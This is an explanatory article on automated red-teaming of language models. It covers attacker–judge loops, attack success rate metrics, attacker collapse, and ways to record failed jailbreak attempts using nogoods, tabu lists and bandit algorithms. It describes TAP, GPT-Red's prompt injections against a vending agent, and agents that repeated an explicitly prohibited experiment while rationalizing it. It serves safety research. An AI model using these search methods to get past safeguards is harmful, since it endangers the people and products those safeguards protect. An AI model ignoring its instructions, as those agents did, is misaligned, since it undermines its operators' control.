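# Recording and avoiding failed attacks in automated red-teaming of language models

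## How automated red-teaming searches for harmful prompts

Automated red-teaming uses software to search for prompts that make a language model produce harmful output. Red-teaming in general means deliberately attacking a system, usually one's own, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. People first red-teamed language models by hand, and still do. When the process is automated, one program generates prompts and another classifies each response as harmful or not, a cycle that can run thousands of times. Most of the prompts fail to produce anything harmful. Researchers disagree about what a search should do with those failures, and many systems discard them.

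### Attacker, target and judge

The program that proposes prompts is the attacker, and it is often a language model itself. The model under test is the target. The judge decides whether a response counts as harmful; it can be a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier, another language model or a person. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. The attacker writes a prompt aimed at some goal, for instance getting the target to write a letter that falsely accuses someone.
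2. The target responds.
3. The judge takes the prompt and the response and returns a verdict, sometimes with a score.
4. The verdict goes back to the attacker, which uses it to choose or rewrite the next prompt.

*Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), an overview from the bank Capital One, marks the fourth step as optional. A program can work through a fixed list of prompts and ignore the results. But a program that uses its failures has to do so in the fourth step, because that is the only step where a past result can affect a later prompt.

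*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025) treats the attacker's job as a search problem. It has a state space (the prompts the program can try), a goal (a harmful response) and an operation that turns one prompt into the next, such as asking a language model for a rewrite. This framing is useful because computer scientists have long studied search and have many methods to avoid repeating states already tried.

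Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) explain in *HarmBench* that developers run the loop before release to fix holes in a model's defences, and that manual testers cannot cover the range of situations a general-purpose model will face. Purpura and colleagues note, for example, that GPT-4 was vulnerable to attacks in languages with little training data, which its safety training had not covered.

After releasing a model, developers use the loop to test it inside real products and to prepare the next one. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that OpenAI trained mainly to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a message or web page to override the developer's instructions to the model. OpenAI ran GPT-Red against its past models up to GPT-5.5 and against a working vending-machine agent in its office, which GPT-Red got to sell an expensive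 item for 50 cents. OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red and its precursors in training each production model since GPT-5.2.

### The 2022 experiment

Much of this follows a pattern that Perez, Huang and colleagues set in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was Gopher too, and the judge was a smaller classifier that they had trained to spot offensive replies. Given only the opening of a list of questions to ask someone, the attacker wrote 500,000 distinct questions, of which 18,444, or 3.7%, drew an offensive reply. (Perez and colleagues call these "failing test cases", because the target failed. A failed attack, in the usual sense, is one of the other 481,500 or so.)

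They then used the results to build stronger attackers. One version put earlier questions into the attacker's prompt as examples, chosen at random but with a strong bias towards those the judge had scored as most offensive. Another fine-tuned the attacker on only the successful questions. A third used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each good result, so failures counted only as low reward. None of these versions kept a list of failed questions to avoid.

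Perez and colleagues saw one use for failed attacks. If a large batch of prompts draws no harmful replies, the team has evidence that the target is low-risk on prompts of that kind. The strength of that evidence depends on how varied the batch was.

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, released 38,961 attacks from Anthropic's red-teaming effort that year, less than a tenth as many as in DeepMind's first batch. Purpura and colleagues cite that project for the observation that human crowdworkers, too, can write attacks that follow a template without adding much coverage.

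### Attempts and combinations

An attempt is one prompt that the attacker sends to the target, together with one response and one verdict. A red team can compare two attempts by describing their prompts in terms of factors, which are the dimensions along which prompts vary, such as topic, framing or language. A combination is one value for each factor.

Suppose a team works with 10 topics, 8 framings (a fictional story, say, or a claim of authority), 6 languages and 5 conversation lengths. That gives

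10 × 8 × 6 × 5 = 2,400 combinations.

Suppose also that the team can make only 300 attempts. If it never repeats a combination, it will try one in eight of them, and each repeat leaves one more combination untried.

Real search spaces can be far larger than 2,400 combinations. The system in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) assembles its instructions from more than 50,000 queries and 13,000 tactics, and one query with two tactics already allows over 8 trillion compositions. No budget could cover more than a tiny fraction of these, so a search has to use results from the combinations it has tried to judge the ones it hasn't. The same is true, to a lesser degree, when a search can make only 300 attempts among 2,400 combinations.

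A failure record is any stored information that shows an attempt or a combination failed. Examples are a text file of failed prompts and a tally of how often each framing has failed.

### Two rates with one name

Researchers usually report results as an attack success rate, or ASR, and they use the name for two different fractions. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) divides successful attacks by attempted attacks, which is ASR per attempt. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the formula for the other common version, ASR per goal, which counts a goal as met if any of up to *K* responses passes the judge:

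ASR per goal = (goals with at least one success) / (all goals).

The gap between the two can be very large. Take 26 goals with eight attempts each, 208 attempts in all, and suppose that 13 attempts succeed, each on a different goal. ASR per attempt is 6.25%. ASR per goal is 50%. Nguyen and colleagues show how the number of tries alone drives this. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

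1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*,

so an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. The formula assumes a fixed *p*, which an attacker that adapts between attempts would break.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a published comparison that scored two methods on different numbers of responses. The method that scored 89% could draw on 392 responses per goal, while its rival, which scored 31%, had only one.

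ASR per goal hides failed attempts, since a goal achieved on the eighth try counts the same as one achieved on the first. ASR per attempt counts them, but an attacker can raise it by repeating a prompt that already works. In the example above, an attacker that found one reliable prompt and sent it 300 times would score 100% after testing only one of the 2,400 combinations.

### How a search comes to repeat itself

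In their 2022 experiment, Perez and colleagues trained an attacker model with reinforcement learning and penalized it for straying from the starting model. With the weakest penalty they tried, the attacker drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". It had found one effective question, about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it, and was generating variations of it.

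Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, measured the same effect over a longer training run. In each round the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 goals, and each attack earns a reward *r* of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then weights each attack by its advantage,

*A* = (*r* − mean reward of the 16) / (standard deviation of the 16),

leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the text more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. If 2 of the 16 succeed, the mean is 0.125, and each success carries seven times the weight of each failure (0.875 against 0.125). If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from any of them. That is a common case early on. In the first rounds, when about 4% of attacks succeeded, only 39% of the groups of 16 carried any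 signal.

After 24 updates in each of three runs, the attacker succeeded much more often, but its attacks became much less varied. The share of goals for which the first attack succeeded rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. The attacks on a given goal kept only 61 to 63% of their original spread, measured by the average distance between their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning).

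In a follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) looked for the cause of this narrowing. Attacks closest to a success from the previous round succeeded 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those closest to a failure, which gives the attacker a reason to stay near old successes. The narrowing also appeared when the target never changed, and it came sooner. By the twelfth update, the spread of attacks had dropped to 50%, compared with 89% when the target trained alongside the attacker. The target's improving defences therefore probably don't explain the narrowing, though Tava had only one run per condition and does not claim to have isolated a single cause.

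An attacker can also get stuck repeating similar prompts that have never succeeded. In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) removed the term that rewarded variety, and the attacker ended up writing prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you". None of those prompts produced toxic text. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found that attackers trained against a single target collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies, and that using a varied set of targets helped.

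Lack of memory is the other source of repetition, and it wastes more attempts when the attacker favors a few combinations. An attacker that draws uniformly at random from the 2,400 combinations, with no record of what it has tried, will reach about 282 different ones in 300 attempts. Keeping a record would save only about 18 attempts, which hardly justifies building one. But if 80% of the attempts go to two pairs of topic and framing, which together cover 60 combinations, the same 300 attempts reach only about 118 different combinations, and a record would help much more.

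Written notes may not be enough. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports the same problem in AI agents that run machine-learning experiments rather than red-teaming. One system repeated a failed attempt to train for 100 epochs at least six times, although its instructions explicitly prohibited testing that again. The paper's explanation is partly that the agents' context window could not hold the full history, and partly that the agents kept producing reasons why this time was different.

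Red-teaming systems mostly record successful attacks. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) sorts earlier methods by whether they retain prompts, strategies or whole programs, and finds that they record what worked. The attacker in *RedCodeAgent* (2025) stores successful runs and retrieves them as demonstrations for similar tasks. *Adaptive Instruction Composition* keeps a blocklist of combinations that have already succeeded, so that the search has to look for related ones instead of repeating them.

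Past attempts may hold useful information whether or not they succeeded. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made its queries one after another, seeing the earlier results each time, with one that spent the same number of queries on independent attempts. The sequential attacker met more goals, and its lead grew with the number of queries. The experiment does not show how much of that lead came from the failures themselves and how much came from refining near-successes.

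### What counts as the same attempt

*AgenticRed* (2026) is a rare example of a system that keeps an explicit store of failed prompts. Before each new attack, an agent checks the store and skips the candidate prompt if it exactly matches one already there. This check makes sense in that system because its designers set the target model to give a reproducible response to each prompt. Most deployed models sample their responses at random, so the same prompt can get a different result.

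A failed prompt with a few words changed will pass a check for exact duplicates. Detecting such near-duplicates requires a measure of similarity and a threshold. Tava counts two attacks on the same goal as near-duplicates when the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above 0.95. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and a near-duplicate of a failed prompt may still succeed. The diversity measure in *PersonaTeaming* is based on the idea that successful and unsuccessful prompts may differ only in some detail of phrasing or tone.

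A prompt can also be new in every sentence and still repeat an old combination. For example, two prompts could both cover financial fraud through a fictional story, in Portuguese, over three turns. If the stories have different characters and plots, the prompts may share so few phrases that neither a text comparison nor a similarity threshold would connect them, even though they test the same one of the 2,400 combinations. Only a record that stores the factor values will show the repetition. Conversely, translating a prompt moves it to a new combination without changing its content.

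A team that avoids only exact repeats of a failed prompt gives up one string. It gives up far more if it bars the prompt's whole combination of features, because that excludes every prompt fitting the description, possibly after a single badly written attempt.

### Four things to do with a failure

- A search can forbid what failed, and turn it into a rule like the "nogoods" of constraint solving, which are sets of choices that a solver has proved to be part of no solution.
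- It can treat each failure as statistical evidence and try similar prompts less often, as a bandit algorithm does when it divides trials between options that have done well and options it has hardly tried.
- It can spread its attempts across many kinds of attack, with an archive that keeps the best attempts found for each kind, so that failures in any one place matter less.
- Or it can train the attacker on its failures, so that the model itself becomes less likely to write prompts of that sort.

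## The case for turning failures into rules

The best argument for forbidding failed attacks in red-teaming is that learning from failure has worked well in constraint solvers. These programs look for a set of choices that satisfies a list of conditions, such as a timetable without clashes or a set of software packages that can run together. They often hit dead ends, and since the 1970s researchers have built solvers that work out why a dead end happened and store the reason as a new rule, called a nogood, so that the search avoids the same mistake everywhere else.

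The idea goes back to a program for analysing electrical circuits. *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976) describes how the program recorded the rule and earlier facts behind every fact it deduced. When a line of analysis failed, the program used those records to narrow the rest of the search. Zabih, McAllester and Chapman (1987) explain the method as a way to prune a search tree. *Constraint Satisfaction*, an overview of the field, credits Stallman and Sussman, along with later work by Dechter (1990), with recording the reasons for a dead end as new constraints.

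### From a dead end to a rule

Most later work concerns Boolean satisfiability, or SAT, in which every choice is between true and false. Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2008), in *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers*, start from the plain method, backtracking:

1. The solver picks a variable and gives it a value.
2. It works out everything which that choice forces, given the rules.
3. If no rule is broken, it picks another variable.
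4. If a rule is broken (a conflict), it undoes its latest choice and tries the other value. When both values have failed, it goes back one choice further.

If it runs out of choices to undo, the problem has no solution.

The fourth step is weak because the latest choice may have nothing to do with the conflict. If the mistake was the second choice of twenty, the solver may have to try up to 262,144 settings of the eighteen after it before returning to the second.

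Marques-Silva and colleagues work through a small conflict that is easier to follow as a problem about installing software. Take eight packages, A to H, and six rules:

1. B and C together require D.
2. C requires E.
3. D and E together require F.
4. F requires G.
5. A and F together require H.
6. G and H cannot run on the same machine.

Suppose the solver chooses to install five packages, in the order W, A, B, Y, C. W and Y appear in none of the six rules. The first four choices force nothing. Choosing C then forces D by rule 1, E by rule 2, F by rule 3, G by rule 4 and H by rule 5. Installing both G and H breaks rule 6, so the solver has a conflict.

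Conflict analysis starts from the clash and works backwards, replacing each package with whatever forced it:

- The clash is between G and H.
- F forced G, which leaves F and H.
- A and F forced H, which leaves A and F.

The solver can stop there and store the rule "never A with F", or it can trace the conflict further back. D and E forced F, B and C forced D, and C forced E, so the clash follows from A, B and C, and the rule is "never A, B and C together". Both rules are nogoods. Neither was on the original list, and neither includes W or Y, although the solver had chosen both before the conflict.

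The new rule also determines how far back the solver should go. A was its second choice, and once A is in, "never A with F" keeps F out. So the solver can return straight to that choice, drop B, Y and C together, mark F as excluded and continue from there. This is called backjumping, whereas plain backtracking would have dropped only C.

Solvers differ in when they jump. *GRASP* (Marques-Silva and Sakallah, 1999) describes the solver that brought this kind of analysis to SAT. In this example, it would stay at the fifth choice and reverse it. *Chaff* (Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues, 2001) describes a later solver that always jumps. Redoing a few harmless choices takes little work, and Marques-Silva and colleagues report that Chaff stores far fewer rules than GRASP. Even GRASP's jumps could be long. Marques-Silva and Sakallah estimate that on some test problems, a jump may have saved a search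 through millions of positions.

### Why the rule cannot exclude a solution

Each step of the analysis combines two rules that already hold. Rule 4 (F requires G) and rule 6 (never G with H) together give "never F with H", so any installation that obeys the first two also obeys the third. Every later step works the same way, so every rule the solver stores follows logically from the original list. Adding the rule removes no solutions, only dead ends that the solver would otherwise have had to search one at a time.

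Marques-Silva and Sakallah write that conflicts arise because certain rules are missing from the description of the problem. The rule "never A with F" was already true before the conflict, and the conflict was an opportunity to add it to the description.

If a problem has no solution, the learned rules also form a proof that none exists, which another program can check. Search methods that only move from one promising candidate to the next cannot provide such a proof, however long they run. A proof of this kind for a language model would be valuable to a red team because it would show that no prompt of a certain kind works.

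But the guarantee depends on the original list being correct. If rule 6 were wrong, and G and H could run together, the solver would rule out working installations and nothing in its records would reveal the error. The guarantee also assumes that a clash is permanent, as it is for incompatible packages.

### Short rules, deleted rules and restarts

A short rule is more useful than a long one because each added condition halves the number of combinations the rule excludes. Of the 256 ways to install or leave out eight packages, "never A, B and C together" excludes 32, while "never A with F" excludes 64. Chaff and most later solvers therefore stop the analysis as soon as only one package from the latest round of choices is left, which was F in the example. Finding that point takes little computation because the solver has already recorded what forced what. The shorter rule also applies when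 F is installed for a different reason.

Storing every rule can take more time than it saves. Marques-Silva and Sakallah ran GRASP on problems from circuit testing with different limits on the length of the rules it could store, from 0 to 100 conditions. As they raised the limit, the solver backtracked less, but its running time fell only until the limit reached about 30 conditions. Beyond that, checking the long rules took more time than they saved. Frost and Dechter (1994), in *Dead-end driven learning*, found something similar on other constraint problems. Learning sped up the search, but for some classes of problem it helped only with a limit on the size of the new constraints.

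In the worst case, the number of stored rules grows exponentially with the number of variables, so solvers also delete rules. When Chaff adds a rule, it also decides when to delete it, based on relevance. It drops the rule once more than a set number of the rule's variables (typically 100 to 200) have lost their values, because by then the search has moved far from where the rule was useful. Other solvers also consider how often a rule has contributed to recent conflicts. Deleting a learned rule can't make an answer wrong, because the original list still implies the rule, but the solver may have to learn it again.

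Solvers also restart. Chaff periodically clears all its current choices but keeps its learned rules, so it can revise early choices using what it has learned since. It may do this thousands of times on a hard problem, although Moskewicz and colleagues say that turning restarts off often gives similar results. A solver that both restarts and deletes rules could in principle repeat the same search forever. As remedies, Marques-Silva and colleagues mention making each run longer than the last or keeping at least one learned rule from every run.

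Chaff uses its conflicts to choose what to try next, as well as to rule out parts of the search. It keeps a counter for each value of each variable, raises the counters of the values that appear in a newly learned rule, and periodically divides all the counters by a constant so that old conflicts fade. At each choice, it takes the value with the highest counter, which steers the search towards satisfying the most recently learned rules. Moskewicz and colleagues found that this made the solver about ten times faster on the hardest problems.

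The GRASP experiments are better evidence than Chaff's speed of how much learning rules helps a solver. Chaff was ten to a hundred times faster than its rivals on difficult problems, but GRASP was one of those rivals and used the same kind of conflict analysis. On circuit-testing problems, GRASP finished every case within the time limit of 10,000 seconds, while all but one of the other solvers failed to finish many. Results on a broader set of problems were mixed. A solver called POSIT was faster on five classes of problem, and on most of these GRASP did about as much searching but spent extra time analysing its conflicts. On easy problems, learning from failure takes more time than it saves.

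### Tabu search and temporary bans

Another tradition in computer science also forbids moves, but without proof. *Tabu Search* (Glover, 1989) starts from hill climbing, which improves a solution by small changes and stops when no change makes it better. A much better solution may be reachable only through worse ones, so tabu search takes the best move available even if it makes things worse. The best next move would then often be to go straight back. To prevent this, the search keeps a tabu list, which bans undoing a move until *t* more moves have been made.

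The bans are usually broader than the move that caused them. One of Glover's examples is to divide weighted items among several sets so that the total weight of each set comes close to a target. When the search moves an item out of a set, it bans putting any item of that weight back into the set, including items it has never tried there. Some of the moves it rules out may be good ones. Glover has two safeguards for this besides the time limit:

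- If a banned move would lead to a solution that beats a recorded standard (the aspiration level), the search may make it anyway.
- If every available move is banned, the search lifts the oldest bans first.

Glover's list rests on the conjecture that a search which keeps moving away from its recent positions is unlikely to return to them. He doesn't claim that the banned moves are bad. In practice, he found a stable range of values for *t* that prevented loops and produced very good solutions, and he invited other researchers to develop a theory to explain why. He also reports that lists that stop the search from repeating moves, rather than reversing them, typically work badly. Such a list lets the search step back to the solution it has just left.

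A red team could do the same. After a fictional story in Portuguese failed, for example, it could bar that combination of framing and language for the next 50 attempts. If the ban turned out to be wrong, the team would lose some time but could still try the combination later. The aspiration level is harder to adopt. Glover's search can calculate how good a solution would be before moving to it, whereas a red team normally has to send a prompt to learn whether it works. To override a ban sensibly, the team would need some way to predict whether the barred prompt would succeed.

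### What broad rules could save a red team

In the example with 2,400 combinations (10 topics, 8 framings, 6 languages and 5 lengths) and 300 attempts, the value of a rule depends on how many factors it leaves open:

| What the rule fixes | Combinations it removes | Share of the 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| Topic, framing, language and length | 1 | 0.04% |
| Topic, framing and language | 5 | 0.2% |
| Framing and language | 50 | 2.1% |
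| Language | 400 | 16.7% |

A record of exact combinations removes only the amount in the first row. A rule against one pair of framing and language removes fifty times as much, which is the strongest reason for a red team to want rules.

Suppose that 12 of the 48 pairs of framing and language are hopeless. They account for 600 combinations, so a program choosing at random among all 2,400 would waste about 75 of its 300 attempts on them. If it could rule out a hopeless pair after one failure, it would waste only 12, freeing 63 attempts, about a fifth of the total, for other combinations.

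Another advantage of rules over looser forms of memory is that ordinary code can enforce them. A language model can find reasons to ignore a written instruction, as the agents in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* did. A program that checks each proposed combination against a list can block any listed ones regardless of the model's reasoning.

Keeping the rules for the next model would also be attractive, but it's doubtful that they would still hold. Marques-Silva and colleagues note that solvers can often reuse rules learned on one problem for a related one. This is safe as long as the conditions behind the rule still hold. A new version of a language model usually comes with new training, which may have changed whatever made the old version refuse.

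### How little an exact record saves

The most cautious kind of rule excludes only exact repeats of failed attacks. The effort it saves depends on how often the search would have repeated itself, and that rate is easy to estimate when the search samples at random.

Among *n* draws there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. If the space holds *N* equally likely combinations, any given pair coincides with probability 1/*N*, so the expected number of coinciding pairs is

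*n*(*n* − 1) / (2*N*).

For 300 draws from 2,400 combinations, this gives 44,850 / 2,400, or about 19. That is slightly more than the roughly 18 attempts a record would save, because three draws of the same combination make three pairs but waste only two attempts.

A record of exact attempts would save almost no work when instructions are drawn at random from a large space. *Adaptive Instruction Composition* can assemble roughly 8.9 trillion instructions. Among 10,000 random draws, the expected number of matching pairs is about 0.000006, and it would take around 4.2 million draws to expect even one. An attacker that has narrowed to a few prompts will repeat itself far more often, but mostly in near-copies, which an exact record doesn't catch.

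Broader rules have a similar problem. Each of the 8.9 trillion instructions uses only two of some 13,000 tactics, so a rule against one tactic would remove about one instruction in 6,500. In a random search of 10,000 attempts, that would prevent one or two. A rule would have to cover hundreds of tactics to make a difference to such a search.

### Tree of Attacks with Pruning

The existing red-teaming method most similar to these is probably TAP, which Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Tree of Attacks*. It searches a tree whose root is the original harmful request. In each round, the attacker writes four variations of every prompt at the tips of the tree. An evaluator, which is another language model, deletes the variations that are off-topic. The program sends the rest to the target, and the evaluator scores each response from 1 to 10. The search ends if a response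 scores 10. Otherwise, the program keeps the ten highest-scoring prompts, deletes the others and starts another round, up to a maximum depth of ten.

Mehrotra and colleagues measured what the parts contribute by removing them one at a time, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target and 50 harmful requests as the goals:

| Version | ASR per goal | Mean queries per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
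| No off-topic check | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching | 48% | 33.1 |

Mehrotra and colleagues ran the version without branching up to 40 times per goal and counted the goal as achieved if any run succeeded, but it still did much worse than the full method. Removing the off-topic check more than doubled the number of queries, yet lowered the success rate. They suggest that off-topic prompts can fill the ten places kept at the end of a round and push out every on-topic prompt.

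This is good evidence that throwing out candidates can help a search, but it doesn't show whether learning from failure helps. The off-topic check compares a new prompt with the original request and doesn't use past failures. TAP responds to failure only when it cuts the prompts to the ten best, and all three versions kept that cut.

TAP also stores nothing like a nogood. When it deletes a prompt, it removes only that leaf of the tree, and the attacker can still write the same prompt on another branch. Each surviving branch keeps a history of its own prompts, responses and scores, which the attacker reads before writing the next variation. A failure can therefore influence later attempts on the same branch, but not other branches or the search for the next goal.

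A single arXiv search found no system that applies clause learning (the solvers' term for learning rules from conflicts) to attacks on language models. The search would probably have missed a system that describes its rules in different words.

### What a refusal leaves out

The method may be hard to transfer to red-teaming. A solver can run into a conflict after making only five of thousands of choices, so a single failure can rule out many combinations. A red-teaming program, however, gets a result only after it has fixed every factor and written a complete prompt. Mehrotra and colleagues make a related point about Tree of Thoughts, which lets a language model explore partial lines of reasoning and back out of them. They say it doesn't apply directly to their problem because writing a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safety training) does not break down into individual steps.

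A refusal also doesn't show what caused it. The solver could shorten its rule from three packages to two because it had recorded which choices forced which others. If a fictional story about financial fraud in Portuguese over three turns fails, the cause may have been the topic, the framing, or a clumsy sentence. To shorten the record from one combination to the pair of framing and language, the program has to test some of the other 49 combinations with that pair, and then assume that the untested ones would fail too. Whether one failure predicts others in this way depends on the target model and can't be deduced.

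Some red-teaming rules can be properly derived. A framing that works by building trust over several turns can't be used in a one-turn conversation, so a rule excluding that pairing removes 60 of the 2,400 combinations without any risk. A rule can also safely exclude prompts that are longer than the target accepts. In that case an error message gives the cause, so a program could learn the rule from one failure and keep it permanently. These rules are worth having, but they only cover which tests can be run and provide no information about the target's defences.

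For everything else, the team has to decide how many failures justify a ban. Suppose that prompts using a good pair of framing and language succeed 10% of the time, independently of one another. A program that bans a pair when its first attempt fails will ban 90% of the good pairs. If it waits for five failures in a row, it will still ban 59% of them, and its saving on the 12 hopeless pairs in the earlier example will drop from 63 attempts to about 20. To ban fewer than 5% of good pairs, it would have to wait for 29 straight failures, and 300 attempts would then be enough to judge only ten of the 48 pairs.

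## The case for treating failures as statistical evidence

A search can keep a tally for each option and lower that option's priority a little after every failure. It never bans an option, so it doesn't need a threshold for banning one. An option with fifty failures gets very few attempts, but a good option that started badly can still recover.

Computer scientists call methods that work this way bandit algorithms, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler with a limited number of coins faces a row of machines that pay out at different, unknown rates. Playing the machine with the best record so far (exploitation) earns the most if the record is right, but the gambler has to try the others (exploration) to find out if it's wrong. In red-teaming, the machines are framings, languages or combinations of them, and each coin is an attempt.

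These algorithms need data on failures as much as on successes. Most red-teaming systems record only the attacks that worked, so five successes in ten attempts look the same as five in 500.

### Upper confidence bounds

One kind of bandit algorithm ranks options by an optimistic estimate of their success rate, the upper confidence bound or UCB. Wen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JailbreakSkill*, use this version:

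score = *m* + *c* √(ln *N* / *n*)

Here *m* is the option's average result so far, *n* is the number of attempts with that option, and *N* is the total number of attempts across all options. The second term is a bonus for options with few attempts. The constant *c* sets the size of the bonus, and Wen and colleagues use 0.45.

Suppose a red team has made 60 attempts with three framings:

| Framing | Attempts | Successes | Average | Bonus | Score |
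|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 8 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.344 |
| B | 15 | 1 | 0.067 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| C | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.407 | 0.407 |

The program tries C next, although C has never worked, because five failures are weak evidence. Each further failure shrinks C's bonus. After C's eighth failure, its score is 0.324 and A has the highest score, 0.345.

The program can still return to C. While it uses A, *N* grows and C's *n* stays at eight, so C's score slowly rises again. If A keeps succeeding one time in five, the program tries C again after 12 more attempts. If C fails again, the next wait is longer.

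### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling instead explores through random draws. For each option, the program keeps a probability distribution over the possible success rates. Before each attempt, it draws one random value from every distribution and tries the option with the highest value. An option with little evidence has a wide distribution, so its value is sometimes high enough for the program to try it.

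When each attempt either succeeds or fails, the usual choice is the Beta distribution, and anyone can update it by hand. Let *p* be the unknown success rate of a new framing, and start by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A failure has probability 1 − *p*, so Bayes' rule multiplies the curve by 1 − *p* and rescales it. After *k* failures and no successes, the density is

(*k* + 1)(1 − *p*)^*k*,

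and the chance that a draw exceeds some value *x* is (1 − *x*)^(*k* + 1).

The general form is Beta(*a*, *b*), whose density is proportional to *p*^(*a* − 1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b* − 1) and whose mean is *a*/(*a* + *b*). The flat starting curve is Beta(1, 1). Each success adds 1 to *a* and each failure adds 1 to *b*.

Suppose the new framing fails five times and then succeeds. It has one rival, which has had so many attempts that its draws all fall very close to 20%. The last column gives the chance that the new framing wins the next draw:

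| Result so far | Distribution | Mean | Chance of a draw above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 0.50 | 80% |
| 1 failure | Beta(1, 2) | 0.33 | 64% |
| 2 failures | Beta(1, 3) | 0.25 | 51% |
| 3 failures | Beta(1, 4) | 0.20 | 41% |
| 4 failures | Beta(1, 5) | 0.17 | 33% |
| 5 failures | Beta(1, 6) | 0.14 | 26% |
| 5 failures, 1 success | Beta(2, 6) | 0.25 | 58% |

A program that banned the framing after five failures would have missed the success. Thompson sampling still gives the framing about one attempt in four after those failures, and the single success more than doubles its share of attempts. If the failures had continued, its chance of being chosen would have fallen to about 1% after 20 failures and to one in 88,000 after 50.

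### Bandits compared with a short trial

A simpler way to use results is to test every option on a small sample and use the best one from then on. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, compared this with bandits that chose among 70 known jailbreak methods. They used 9,036 harmful queries for exploration and 1,239 for the final test, against 15 open-weight models. This simpler method tried all 70 jailbreaks on about the first 129 exploration queries, which takes roughly as many attempts as trying one jailbreak on each of the 9,036.

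For one target, the researchers searched for a query order that would make the short trial choose a poor method. In the order they found, the trial picked a method that succeeded on only 5.1% of the test queries, while Thompson sampling reached 67.2% after exploring in the same order. Because they chose the order deliberately, the result doesn't show how often a short trial does this badly. Across all 15 targets, Thompson sampling beat a uniformly random choice of method by about 37 percentage points.

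The bandit algorithms also did better with more evidence. When Shukla and colleagues skipped the exploration phase, success fell sharply for the algorithms that received results only for the methods they tried. When the algorithms could keep updating during the final test, two gained 5 and 6 points.

Few red teams could explore that much. In the example with 2,400 combinations and 300 attempts, each of the 48 pairs of framing and language would get about six attempts, which the table above shows is too few to settle much. The program could instead keep one tally for each of the 8 framings and one for each of the 6 languages, with about 37 attempts per framing and 50 per language. But this assumes that a framing that fails in Portuguese is also less likely to work in Polish.

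### Adaptive Instruction Composition

*Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, from researchers at Capital One, applies the same idea to a space in which almost no option will be tried twice. It builds on WildTeaming, an earlier system whose developers collected 50,500 harmful queries and 13,311 jailbreak tactics from the internet. WildTeaming combines queries and tactics at random, while the Capital One system uses the same material but learns which combinations to prefer.

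In the main experiments, each instruction to the attacker pairs one query with one tactic, which allows about 672 million combinations. A trial goes as follows:

1. The program draws 500 candidate combinations at random, since it could not score all 672 million.
2. An embedding model converts each query and each tactic into 768 numbers, and the program compresses these to ten. Each candidate thus becomes a list of 20 numbers.
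3. A small neural network, with 2,201 adjustable weights, predicts how likely each candidate is to succeed. The program also calculates how uncertain each prediction is.
4. For each candidate, the program draws a random value from a bell curve centred on the prediction, with a width set by the uncertainty. It takes the candidate with the highest draw.
5. The attacker writes a prompt from that combination, the target responds, and the judge returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. If a classifier finds the prompt off-topic, the program starts again with a new combination.
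6. The program adjusts the network's weights to fit all the results so far.

This is Thompson sampling with a neural network instead of separate tallies. Texts with similar meanings have similar numbers, so a failure lowers the prediction for every candidate that resembles the failed one, including ones the program has never tried.

The uncertainty comes from the network's gradient, *g*, which measures how much the prediction would change if each weight changed slightly. The variance of the bell curve is

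σ² = λ *g*ᵀ *U*⁻¹ *g*.

The matrix *U* starts as λ times the identity matrix, and each trial adds *g* *g*ᵀ to it, so it records which weights past trials have informed. A candidate unlike any tried so far has a gradient in a direction that past gradients barely cover, so the candidate's variance stays high.

The setting λ controls how long the system keeps exploring. For example, in a network with a single weight and a gradient that is always 1, the variance after *m* trials is λ/(λ + *m*). With λ = 1, the standard deviation after ten trials is 0.30, which is large enough that a candidate with a poor prediction can still be chosen. With λ = 0.01, it is 0.03, and the candidate with the best prediction is nearly always chosen. For attacks on Llama-3-70B, the paper calls λ = 1 "subtle" and λ = 0.01 "aggressive".

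The system's blocklist holds only combinations that have succeeded. Adding the failed ones would change almost nothing, because random draws from a space this large rarely repeat a combination.

### What 10,000 trials found

The main experiment ran random combination and both settings for 10,000 trials each. These are the results with Llama-3-70B as the target:

| Version | ASR per attempt | Distinct successful queries | Similarity of successful attacks | Similarity of successful queries |
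|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random combination | 0.088 | 864 | 0.262 | 0.146 |
| Exploratory | 0.155 | 1,321 | 0.265 | 0.152 |
| Exploitative | 0.450 | 1,052 | 0.352 | 0.240 |

The similarity columns give the average cosine similarity between embeddings, so higher numbers mean less variety.

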